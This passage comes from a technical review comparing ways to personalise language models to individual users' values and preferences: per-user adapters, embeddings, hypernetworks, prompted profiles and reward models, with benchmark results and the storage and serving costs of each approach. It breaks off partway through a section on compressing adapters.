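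In PerFit, Liu and colleagues train one such module on all users and a second for each user. For film tagging, the personal module has 65,544 parameters, about 1.6% of the 4.2 million in the LoRA adapter. They report an average reduction in parameters of 92.3% over six tasks. PerFit's accuracy in film tagging was 63.0%, against 60.0% for OPPU, but it scored slightly lower than OPPU in paraphrasing tweets. Each new user still needs a training run on their own history, and the test users again had very long histories.

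PerFit needs fewer people than OPPU for its first stage. With ten people, PerFit scored 53.5% in film tagging and OPPU scored 16.8%. With 100, PerFit scored 58.7% and OPPU 53.8%. Liu and colleagues also argue that PerFit's lead over other methods grows as the base model shrinks, but their published scores for the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 are identical on all eight measures. At least one set looks like a copying error, so the claim is hard to assess.

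### A learned embedding for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) represents each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model receives along with the question. All users' comparisons train the language model, and each user's own comparisons also shape her embedding. An embedding as wide as one token's in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, about a thousandth as many as the adapter above.

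Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write the loss for the reward-model version as the average over comparisons of

−[α log P(A preferred to B | x, u) + (1 − α) log P(A preferred to B | x, u₀)]

A is the response the user chose, x is the question, u is the user and u₀ is a generic user. The first term trains the model on this user's preferences, and the second uses the same comparison to train it on what people prefer in general. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Personalised DPO replaces the reward model's scores with those of DPO.

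The system can treat a new person as the generic user. After she has made some choices, the developer can freeze everything else and fit an embedding for her, although 4,096 numbers are still a lot to fit from 30 comparisons. Li and colleagues also let the model take written information about a user as input, which could help before she has made any choices. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on comparisons of summaries, each tagged with its annotator, and report that it matched individual preferences better than unpersonalised models did.

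### Adapters for groups and for values

If 50 similar users have made 20 comparisons each, a group adapter can be trained on all 1,000 comparisons. To serve a new user, the developer only has to place her in a group using her profile or first few choices, which takes much less information than fitting an adapter. But the adapter averages over the group's members, so it repeats the problem of pooling on a smaller scale.

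Matching a new user to existing users can also fail to improve predictions. Dong and colleagues gave each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user. With 30 comparisons from the new user, this method predicted 73% of that user's choices, and with 300 it predicted 75%. A single model trained on everyone's pooled data predicted 74%. The dataset included only eight simulated users, so a close match may not have existed.

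Users can also share parts of adapters. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes PER-PCS, in which people contribute pieces of their adapters and assemble new ones from the collection. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Li and Yang share low-rank weights across users when training on human feedback.

Training weights for a value doesn't require data from the user. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, split preferences into three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), each with two opposite settings. They train a separate set of weights for each setting and merge one set from each dimension to suit a user, so six sets cover eight kinds of user. The saving is greater for Schwartz's 19 values, because one adapter per value gives 171 different pairs.

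Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters, one for each Schwartz value, follow the same logic. For the woman with the job offer, a developer could load the adapters for caring and freedom of action together:

W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

The numbers w₁ and w₂ set the strength of each adapter. The developer doesn't need to train anything when a new user arrives, but does have to check how the adapters behave together. Liu and colleagues prove that when one LoRA update follows another, their combined effect on the activations is not generally the sum of their separate effects, because the second acts on activations that the first has changed. For example, an adapter trained alone on caring has never processed activations changed by an adapter for freedom of action.

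### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, use one to produce a user's LoRA adapter without training it. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, works as follows:

1. The base model summarises the user's history, and a search adds the past items most relevant to the question.
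2. A frozen embedding model turns this text into a list of numbers.
3. The hypernetwork takes those numbers, together with a code for one position in the base model, and outputs the matrices A and B for that position. It does this for every position that needs an adapter.

During training, the system generates an adapter from the earlier part of each person's history and measures how well the adapted model predicts the later part. It uses the prediction error to update only the hypernetwork, which therefore learns a general mapping from profiles to adapters. The hypernetwork produces an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, whereas training one with OPPU takes about 20 seconds.

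With Qwen 2.5 7B and users chosen to be unlike those in training, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.1% on classification tasks, compared with 52.8% for OPPU and 53.2% for the unpersonalised model. OPPU trains an adapter directly on each user's data, and these users were not selected for long histories. OPPU did better at predicting product ratings, with an average error of 0.20 points against 0.26. Putting the whole history in the prompt was nearly as good as Profile-to-PEFT on classification, at 57.5%, and slightly better on writing tasks.

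Variety among the training users mattered more than their number. Drawing them from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the F1 score (a measure that balances missed and false labels) for unfamiliar users from about 0.51 to 0.56. Training on all the available users instead of 20% of them barely changed the score. A developer who wants to serve people with unusual priorities would therefore do better to recruit such people than to add more typical users.

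It is less clear how closely the generated adapters fit the individual. Shuffling the profiles cut classification accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, about the level of the unpersonalised model. But using what Tan and colleagues label a random user profile cut it only to 57.0%. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the second means that much of the gain may not depend on having the right person's profile.

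*Using Context Is Not Enough* also avoids a lasting adapter. When a new question arrives, its method, P-TTT, briefly trains a small set of weights on the user's past comparisons, then scores the responses without the history in the prompt. Including the history in the prompt as well made little difference to accuracy, so the temporary weights appear to hold most of the useful information.

### Eight methods on the same data

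Most of these papers use different datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. Dong and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to test eight methods of predicting a user's choices on three datasets. The TL;DR data came from the five annotators who had judged the most summaries. P-SOUPS uses the simulated users from *Personalized Soups*, who were designed to have opposing preferences. Personal-LLM simulates users with eight existing reward models.

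The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly with the largest training sets, which held between 35,000 and 100,000 comparisons.

| Method | What adapts to the user | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Nothing | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Pooled reward model | Nothing | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Retrieval | Three past comparisons in the prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |
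| Conditional reward model | User's ID in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Individual reward models | Separate weights for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Personalised reward model | Learned embedding | 88 | 68 | 86 |
| Variational preference learning | Hidden variable inferred from comparisons | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | Small network that reads past comparisons | 81 | 59 | 51 |

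Individual reward models were a strong baseline on the two simulated datasets, where only the learned embedding beat them. Sharing data through the embedding improved results by up to 6 percentage points. Dong and colleagues found the largest difference between methods, 36%, on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most. A pooled model does no better than guessing there because the users' choices cancel out. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human judges, the individual models did worse than the existing reward model did without further training.

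Sharing also helped only when there was enough data. With 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, individual models got 74% and the learned embedding got 55%. With 10,000, the embedding got 83% and the individual models got 79%. A shared model has to learn what distinguishes users before it can use one person's data to help another, and 1,000 comparisons were apparently too few for that.

Dong and colleagues also tested how well GPO adapts to a new Personal-LLM user with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. They compared it with simpler options such as the pooled model, but left out the learned embedding because fine-tuned reward models of that kind do not directly support new users. The pooled model predicted 74% of choices without using any of the new user's comparisons. Fine-tuning it for one pass on 30, 100 or 300 of them lowered accuracy to 71%, 73% and 72% respectively.

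On Personal-LLM, GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, as good as an individual model trained on a full dataset. Its small network was trained on many sets of examples to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, so no weights change for a new user. But GPO was at chance on P-SOUPS and below the pooled model on TL;DR, so its success may depend on how Personal-LLM simulates people. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, so none of the 30 comparisons is a mistake.

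Average accuracy does not show which users benefit. In Personal-LLM, the method with the best average predicted the most unusual user's choices much less accurately than an individual model did. This user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of the user's choices, the learned embedding 57% and the individual model 71%.

The study also found what Dong and colleagues call a personalisation tax. They tested reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores good responses above bad ones in chat, safety and reasoning. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning after personalisation. Their detailed results suggest a different cause:

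| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on P-SOUPS | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Individual models | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Pooled model | 70 | 58 | 65 |

The pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more than the individual models in every column. On TL;DR, the individual models lost nothing in any of the three columns. The damage therefore seems to come from training on narrow or contradictory comparisons, whoever the model is for. PerFit caused almost no loss on eight commonsense tests: the average went from 64.1% to 64.2% for Qwen and from 59.9% to 59.6% for Llama 2. But Liu and colleagues had trained it on film tags and tweets, and the tests did not cover safety.

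### Room for personalisation

Personalisation helped greatly on P-SOUPS and very little on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues explain this by the room for personalisation, the gap between a pooled model's accuracy for a user and that user's own consistency. When this gap is small, personalisation can improve accuracy only slightly.

In the job example, 70 of the 100 raters choose the family-first answer 88% of the time, and the other 30 choose it 12% of the time. A pooled model always predicts the family-first answer, so it is right 88% of the time for the first group and 12% for the second. A perfect personal model would be right 88% of the time for everyone. Personalisation can therefore improve accuracy by at most 76 percentage points for the 30 and not at all for the 70, or about 23 points on average.

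Dong and colleagues estimated how much personalisation could improve on a pooled model in each dataset. They measured how often each user agreed with the majority, which is roughly the best accuracy a pooled model could reach. On P-SOUPS, users agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time and are perfectly consistent, so personalisation could add 41 to 49 points. On TL;DR, users agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation could add only 3 to 9 points if people are at most 90% consistent, as Dong and colleagues assume. The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and 4 points on TL;DR.

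The 90% figure is weakly supported, because nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair twice. Dong and colleagues take it from the range that psychologists consider desirable for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a questionnaire agree with one another, not how often people repeat their choices. The pooled model's accuracy is also an imperfect baseline. On TL;DR it was 64%, while a perfect pooled model could reach 81% to 87%, so better training on everyone's data could close much of the gap without personalisation.

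A stronger model than Llama 2 (2023) might learn more from the same comparisons. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that larger reward models were not reliably better at predicting personal preferences. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72% on questions about lifestyle and personal development, while the 20-billion-parameter model scored 67% and also did worse in the other two subject areas. These models had learned to judge general quality, so the result doesn't show whether size helps once a model is trained on personal data.

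Later experiments also use amounts of data closer to what a chatbot user might provide. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 100 or 150 training comparisons for each known Reddit annotator and 50 for each new one. It also tests on PRISM, using all the data because there is so little for each participant.

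## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

In a clean comparison, the developer would put each person's data into a prompt, use the same data to train weights for that person, and then ask the people themselves which answers suited them better. The closest experiments each depart from this design. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give every method the same information about a user's values, but they train weights for each value rather than each user. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) train weights for each person, but GPT-4 stands in for the people. Other researchers compare prompting with a fitted reward model, or with a statistical model so small that it can predict choices but not write text.

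### One profile applied in several ways

Poole and Jahanbakhsh drew their value profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who completed the 57-item questionnaire. They picked 152 people, eight for each Schwartz value, whose profiles differed as much as possible. A language model wrote the dilemmas, which were 1,501 first-person stories in which two values from different parts of the circle conflict, as caring and achievement do in the job example. Llama 3.1 8B then gave advice on dilemmas held out from training. In each personalised condition, it wrote 132 answers for each profile, or 20,064 in total.

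For each user and dilemma, the selection rule from the prompting experiments picked two target values. The system applied these values through a prompt, steering vectors or their adapters. The table gives rank correlation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the relative weight of each value in the profile and in the answer and is 0 when the weights match exactly. GPT-4o scored logical quality from 1 to 5.

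| Condition | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 3.995 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.953 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.637 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.811 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.460 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.699 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.163 |
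| Adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.410 |

If three values bear on a question, swapping two neighbouring ones in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.5, which is about the average for the best condition. Even in that condition, the user's top value was also the answer's top value in only about 41% of cases.

Adapters alone did about as well as the selected-value prompt alone, raising the correlation by 0.25 compared with 0.24 for the prompt. Using both did better, with a correlation of 0.52. It would have been 0.62 if the two effects simply added up, so each method kept most of its effect when combined with the other.

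Part of the reason may be that the adapters cover only the two values to emphasise, while the prompt also lists relevant values that the user ranks low. Removing that list lowered the prompt's correlation to 0.295, almost the same as the full-profile prompt's 0.292. The figures come from different numbers of answers, but they suggest that the prompt gains most of its advantage by stating what to play down. This makes sense for the woman with the job offer, because nearly any model will mention her sick father. An answer can fit her better mainly by giving less space to the salary and the title.

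The table provides little evidence about per-user fine-tuning, because the adapters were not trained on any individual user's data. Two users with the same target values for a dilemma load the same weights. The adapters are therefore a stronger way to express values that are already known, and the experiment does not test whether training on one person's choices would work. The adapters also had an advantage in the test, because their training pairs came from the same machine-written collection as the test dilemmas. None of the eight conditions uses a more forceful prompt, so some of the adapters' contribution may just be extra emphasis.

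Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the prompting conditions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights they could not change. The correlation was 0.064 without personalisation, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values. Selecting values helped more than it had with Llama. Stating a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made almost no difference with either model.

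### What human readers noticed

The correlations depend on GPT-4o mini's ratings of how strongly each answer expresses each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked these ratings with 51 people, who each rated five unpersonalised answers and five generated with the selected-value prompt. The average rating for targeted values rose by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding. Ratings for other values hardly changed.

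That difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is small. In the unpersonalised answers, readers rated the other relevant values 3.99 and irrelevant ones 3.23, and the gain is a quarter of that gap. The targeted values were already prominent before personalisation, perhaps because a cautious model discusses both sides of a dilemma.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked readers to rate value expression only in the prompt-only answers, so that style changes from fine-tuning would not influence the ratings. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that readers did not rate answers from the steering or adapter conditions, which had the highest automatic scores.

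A second group of 52 people did rate the adapters, but only for logical quality. They gave unpersonalised answers an average of 4.10, answers from the selected-value prompt 4.04 and answers from the adapters with the prompt 3.88. GPT-4o gave the same answers 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41, so the drop from unpersonalised answers to the adapters was less than half as large in the human ratings. But two people rating the same answer barely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the ratings are too noisy to establish how much reasoning suffers. Neither group said whether they would want the advice themselves.

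### Users who put power or achievement first

Alignment differed consistently between users, which the average correlations don't show. Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped users by their top value and found the strongest alignment for people who put self-transcendence first, a group of values that includes caring and tolerance. Conservation came next, and self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, was lowest across methods. The Gemini results showed a similar gap.

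In the lowest-scoring of the 19 groups, the correlation was −0.04 without personalisation, so answers leaned slightly against the users' priorities. Putting their full profile in the prompt raised it only to 0.04. The selected-value prompt raised it to 0.23, and adding the adapters raised it to 0.41. In the highest-scoring group, the adapters and selected-value prompt together raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.61. The lowest group gained more (0.45 against 0.37) but still ended up with the worse match, largely because it started lower.

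Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that ordinary alignment training makes caring, cautious advice easier for a model to express than ambitious advice. GPT-4o, the judge, may have a similar bias. Among answers produced by changing only the prompt, it gave those built on personal ambition or independence an average of 3.68 for logic and those built on social values 3.86, although it was told to ignore their stance. A developer who tunes a system on such scores could serve ambitious users worse without noticing.

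### Past choices as examples or as training data

All of the above starts from a completed questionnaire. A system that has only a user's past choices must also infer the user's values from them. Prompts have done this better in some experiments, and fitted models in others.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people, who each decided 40 times which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed only in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers gave a language model 20 of each person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 decisions.

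The eight language models averaged 58.6% accuracy without demonstrations and 58.4% with them. Four improved and four got worse. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 59.9% to 54.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 58.5% to 64.2%. The decision tree reached 76.6% and the neural network 82.4%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the neural network reached 76.1%, and no language model exceeded 54.5%.

So 20 decisions contain plenty of information that the language models failed to use, but that information may not have been specific to each person. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 decisions from each of the 132 people and trained one adapter on all 3,960. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy on the remaining decisions rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, although the adapter was not tailored to any individual. A neural network fitted to the same pool reached 76.6% and a decision tree 77.6%.

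Personal data therefore added about 6 percentage points for the neural network and nothing for the decision tree. These differences are approximate because the two tests used different held-out decisions. Still, most of the gap between 58% and 82% seems to come from patterns shared across respondents, which the prompted models also missed.

Per-person adapters also did better than prompts in an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They chose 50 famous people, each of whom disagreed with at least one other about something definable, such as politics or diet. GPT-4 wrote two equal sets of questions for them, one of questions that a particular person might ask an assistant and one of questions that people with opposing positions would want answered differently. GPT-4 then chose the response it thought each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. Each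 person had 100 comparisons for training and 100 for testing.

For ten of these people, Tang and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter each with DPO. They compared the adapters with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, prompted with a few of the person's past choices or a description of the person. Prompting changed the results very little, but the adapters predicted choices much better, especially on the divisive questions.

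The adapters also improved results on the personal questions for people they had not been trained for, so part of what they learned from those questions was common to everyone. Some of this could be GPT-4's bias towards certain answers, since GPT-4 supplied all the labels. The divisive questions are a better test of personalisation. On these, an adapter helped only the person it was trained for, so it did learn something specific to that person.

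A third design did better than both. Tang and colleagues trained a single adapter on many people's comparisons, with a written description of the person before each question, and tested it on people left out of the training. The adapter needs no further training for a new person. Among the types of description that would also be available for someone who isn't famous, the most useful were those GPT-4 wrote from a few of the person's choices, without the person's name.

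When GPT-4 compared written answers, it preferred the shared model with this description to plain Zephyr in 64% of cases, but preferred Zephyr with the same description to plain Zephyr in only 45%. Each figure comes from about 100 questions, so the 45% is compatible with the description having no effect on Zephyr. This suggests that a small model may need training on how to use a description before it benefits from one.

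The quality of the description mattered too. Zephyr's descriptions of people, based on their choices, overlapped in wording only slightly more with an accurate description of the right person (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with one of a random person (0.22). GPT-4's descriptions did a little better, at 0.29 against 0.26. As in the *Deep Value Benchmark* experiments, the models had the most trouble inferring what someone cares about.

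### Demonstrations against reward models

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about demonstrations in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, from the abstracts and titles of researchers, who serve as the users. A model writes a title for an abstract and is scored on how much its title overlaps with the researcher's own. No automatic judge is needed because the user has already written the answer.

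They compared two ways of using an author's past titles. One put eight of them in the prompt, chosen at random or by similarity to the new abstract. The other fitted a reward model to them and used it to guide the choice of each token. The table gives ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, for Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. LoRE, the personal reward model shown, learns a few reward functions from many users and weights them differently for each user.

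| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Personal reward model (LoRE) | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random demonstrations | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the two smaller language models, reward models did better than demonstrations. From 3 billion parameters up, demonstrations did better, and at 7 billion the retrieved titles beat the best reward method by about 3 points. Using more than eight demonstrations improved results further. Rezk and colleagues advise practitioners to use retrieved demonstrations with any model of at least 3 billion parameters.

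The evidence does not show that this advice holds for values. In title writing, a model does better if it reuses an author's vocabulary and habits, such as a coined name followed by a colon, and the past titles most similar to a new abstract are likely to contain some of the right words. But a person's earlier questions about her career give the model no such material to reuse when she asks about her father.

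The experiment also barely tests fine-tuning. Rezk and colleagues consider training a policy for each user too expensive to deploy, and they include only one trained policy, personalised DPO. Its published scores are identical at all four model sizes, so they can't come from four separate models. The 40.7 listed beside the 7-billion-parameter results is therefore not evidence that training does worse than prompting at that size.

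### Reward accuracy and written answers

In the table of title scores, the pooled reward model and LoRE are equal to one decimal place at every size. But the pooled model chose the author's real title over another 85% of the time, compared with 66% for LoRE. Rezk and colleagues take this as a warning about the field, which usually compares personalisation methods by how accurately their reward models predict choices.

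A simpler explanation for this case is that the rejected title belonged to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a model can often reject it by matching the title to the abstract, without any information about the author. A high score therefore need not show that the model has learned personal preferences. The equal title scores also suggest that the two reward models rarely changed the next token. If so, their small lead over the unpersonalised model could come from the decoding procedure they share.

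The other datasets give better support. On the Reddit summaries, Rezk and colleagues added each method's reward to the language model's log-probability, as in reward-guided decoding, and measured how often the total was higher for the summary the user had preferred, which they call policy accuracy. A method that trains a small network for each user predicted 77% of choices as a reward model, but only 50% to 55% when combined with the language model. The language model alone predicted 62% to 65%. LoRE fell only from 83% to 81%, so a reward model's accuracy can carry over when it is combined with a language model.

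Kendall's τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. τ is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two measures agreed on about 54% to 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Only eight methods had both scores, so τ is imprecise. Even so, reward accuracy would clearly have given a developer little help in choosing a method.

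Even policy accuracy did not predict the quality of the titles a method generated. One version of the pooled reward model, which averages its score over all tokens, was among the best at ranking existing titles, with a policy accuracy of 78% at 7 billion parameters. But the titles generated under its guidance scored 38.9, below the unpersonalised model's 45.5. Ranking existing titles does not require scoring unfinished text, which Khanov and colleagues suspected was a problem in ARGS because its reward model was trained on complete responses.

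GenARM, another method in the comparison, is designed to prevent this by training its reward token by token. It did little better, with a ROUGE-1 of 45.2 at 7 billion parameters. However, its titles beat the unguided ones 99.8% of the time when scored by its own reward. Rezk and colleagues point out that earlier claims for reward-guided decoding rest on this kind of circular scoring.

PRISM comes closest to the kind of conversation in which values matter, and there the pooled reward model predicted new users' choices better than any personal one. In the main results, the pooled model was right 77.9% of the time and the best personal method 74.3%, but these figures use only one test comparison for each of 139 users. On the full test set, the pooled model's lead narrowed to 1.8 points, at 64.5% against 62.7%. The new users had provided an average of 14.5 comparisons each, and the reward models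 had only half a billion parameters. These results suggest that the personal methods could not improve on the pooled model with so little data, but they don't rule out that larger models could.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement over demonstrations comes from differences between tasks. Retrieved examples work when a good answer resembles something in the user's history, as a new title resembles old ones. Tan and colleagues' per-user adapters had their clearest advantage over retrieval when the history did not resemble the question. In the kidney decisions, no earlier pair of patients shows the answer to a new pair, so the model has to estimate how the person weighs age against drinking and dependents, which is closer to the role values play in advice.

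The fitted models in the kidney experiment had an easier task than they would with advice, because each patient was already described by a short list of relevant attributes and the models only had to learn how much each one counted. An adapter trained on conversations must also learn which features of the text matter, so 30 comparisons can be too few for it, even though 20 kidney decisions are enough for a small network.

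The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of how informative they are. Tang and colleagues trained each adapter on 100 comparisons, half of them about the topic on which the person had been chosen to differ. If that topic was politics, it came up in about 50 training questions and again in the test. With that much repetition, an adapter can succeed by learning one contrast, such as liberal against conservative. A chatbot user's first 100 choices would be spread over many subjects, and might include only two or three between family and career.

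Model size explains less than the title results suggest. In those results, retrieved demonstrations pulled ahead at 3 billion parameters, but the far larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did worse on the kidney decisions after reading 20 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by nearly 6 points, so newer models may be getting better at this kind of inference. However, DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons step by step before answering, gained only 1 point.

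The measures also reward different things. ROUGE-1 rewards copying an author's words, which suits demonstrations. A rating of how strongly an answer expresses a value rewards anything that pushes hard towards that value, which suits adapters and steering. Accuracy on held-out choices rewards a model that fits past choices, even if it can't generate text. If each method does best on the measure closest to what it does, these results can't be used to rank the methods overall.

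They do suggest dividing the work between small fitted models, which are good at estimating what someone cares about once the relevant features are known, and language models, which are better at applying a priority stated in the prompt. *FaST* (2025) describes a system that uses a fitted model for the first task. It finds a set of readable features in a questionnaire, uses a language model to score responses on each feature, and fits the user's weights on those features to her answers. The woman with the job offer might get a high weight on attention to relatives and a low one on career prospects.

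A developer could then write those priorities into the prompt, as in the selected-value condition. *FaST* instead samples candidate responses, ranks them by the weighted score and fine-tunes the language model on the ranking. Comparing these two uses of the same fitted weights would be much closer to a clean test of the two approaches than any of the comparisons above.

None of these comparisons used a model released in 2026. The newest general-purpose model with a relevant score is Gemini 3 Flash. It was the best frontier model in *Personalized RewardBench*, but it scored below 76% in all three subject areas when judging which response suited a user. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 75% in one of them. But that benchmark tests how well a model judges responses, and it does not compare a prompted frontier model with a fine-tuned one on the same user's data. The adapter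 results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except for the pooled kidney adapters, which used models with up to 27 billion. It is therefore unclear how much an adapter would add to a much stronger model that already follows a written profile well.

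## Cost, updating, privacy and safety

If a written profile and a trained adapter suit users about equally well, a developer may choose between them based on how much each costs to run for many users, how easily users can correct it, and who can see what it records about them.

### Storage

An adapter's size depends on the matrices it corrects. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a small adapter might correct two matrices in each, called the query and value matrices. (This "value" is part of the attention mechanism and has nothing to do with a person's values.) The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, and the value matrix turns 4,096 into 1,024. At rank 8, the adapter has

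32 × 8 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (4,096 + 1,024)] ≈ 3.4 million weights

At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up 6.8 MB. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the storage for N adapters and their shared base model as N·S_a + S_b, where S_a is the size of one adapter and S_b the size of the base model. A million users therefore need 6.8 TB for adapters and 16 GB for the base model. A million fully fine-tuned copies would need 16,000 TB.

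| Stored for each user | Size | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on ten shared reward directions | 20 bytes | 20 MB |
| Scores for 19 values | 38 bytes | 38 MB |
| One steering vector of 4,096 numbers | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| 30 comparisons of 200-word responses, as text | about 70 KB | about 70 GB |
| PerFit's personal module for film tagging | 131 KB | 131 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter | 6.8 MB | 6.8 TB |

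Even the adapters would fit on one large hard disk, so storage alone is a poor reason to reject per-user training. Adapters for named values need even less space, since 19 of this size take about 130 MB however many people use them. Memory close to the graphics processor (GPU) is much scarcer than disk space, and ranking the methods by their use of it gives a different order.

### The cost of each answer

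A model stores data about every token it has processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes 131 KB per token at 16-bit precision. A 500-token description of a user therefore takes up about 66 MB of GPU memory while the model answers, nearly ten times as much as the adapter.

The developer also pays to process those 500 tokens on every query, or 10,000 tokens a day for someone who asks 20 questions. If the profile opens every prompt, the server can cache the processed profile and reuse it, but then it has to hold 66 MB for that user between questions. The selected-value prompt is shorter, but it needs a call to the relevance classifier first, and its wording changes with the question, so the server can reuse less of it.

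With best-of-N selection, a model that writes 16 candidates of 200 tokens each generates 3,200 tokens to deliver 200. It can generate the candidates in parallel, so the user need not wait 16 times as long. Reward-guided decoding that scores ten candidate tokens at each step needs 2,000 scores for a 200-token answer. If the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating the text. Steering adds almost no computation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's two vectors, each added at six layers, require about 49,000 additions per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token.

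### Serving many adapters at once

A GPU works efficiently when it processes many requests in a batch, because it reads the base model's weights once for all of them. An adapter merged into the base weights adds no delay, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* points out for a single adapter. But merging creates a separate model for each user, and requests for different models can't share a batch. Serving engines therefore keep the adapters separate and add each one's correction only to its user's requests in the batch.

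*S-LoRA* (2023) showed that a server can handle large collections of adapters by keeping them in main memory and copying them to the GPU shortly before they are needed. With rank-8 adapters for Llama 7B on one A100 GPU, the system handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Using a separate copy of the model with each adapter merged in, throughput was 2.04 requests per second with five copies, and 100 copies did not fit in memory. The largest machine tested had 670 GB of main memory, enough for at most 98,000 of the 6.8 MB adapters, so a million users with one adapter each would need several such machines or slower loading from disk.

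Throughput hardly fell because only some of the 2,000 adapters were in use at any moment. The number of different adapters in one batch matters far more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured this with 256 requests on an H100 GPU:

| Model | Time per token, 8 adapters | Time per token, 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

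For someone using Mistral, the speed drops from 28 tokens per second to 12.5. Per-user adapters could make the slowdown worse, because nearly every request in a batch comes from a different person. A batch of 256 might contain 256 adapters, twice as many as in the test. With one adapter per value, it could contain at most 19.

Much of the delay comes from wasted work. The serving engine vLLM reserves enough GPU work for each adapter to handle the whole batch, even if only a few requests use it. When Li and colleagues matched the reserved work to the number of requests, throughput with 128 adapters rose to between 2.3 and 2.4 times the original. Switching each adapter off partway through an answer raised it further, to between 2.6 and 3 times the original, but lowered accuracy by an average of 2.9% in relative terms. Their tests covered mathematics, database queries, medicine and science.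 In personal advice, switching the adapter off partway could produce an answer that starts from the user's priorities and drifts back to the base model's.

Adapters also slow a model by a larger percentage when its weights are compressed. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits saves memory and time, but the adapter's computation stays the same. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found that one rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of Qwen3 8B at 16 bits, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits. The paper's system overlaps the adapter's computation with the base model's. For a single request to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, it cut the time per token from 5.59 to 4.76 ms, but with 32 adapters it was only 1% faster than vLLM.

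Merging an adapter at low precision is also risky, because rounding can erase small corrections. An adapter trained cautiously on 30 comparisons makes only small corrections, so they would be among the easiest to erase.

Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, reduce the cost by compressing adapters together. They approximate each correction as

B_i A_i ≈ U Σ_i Vᵀ

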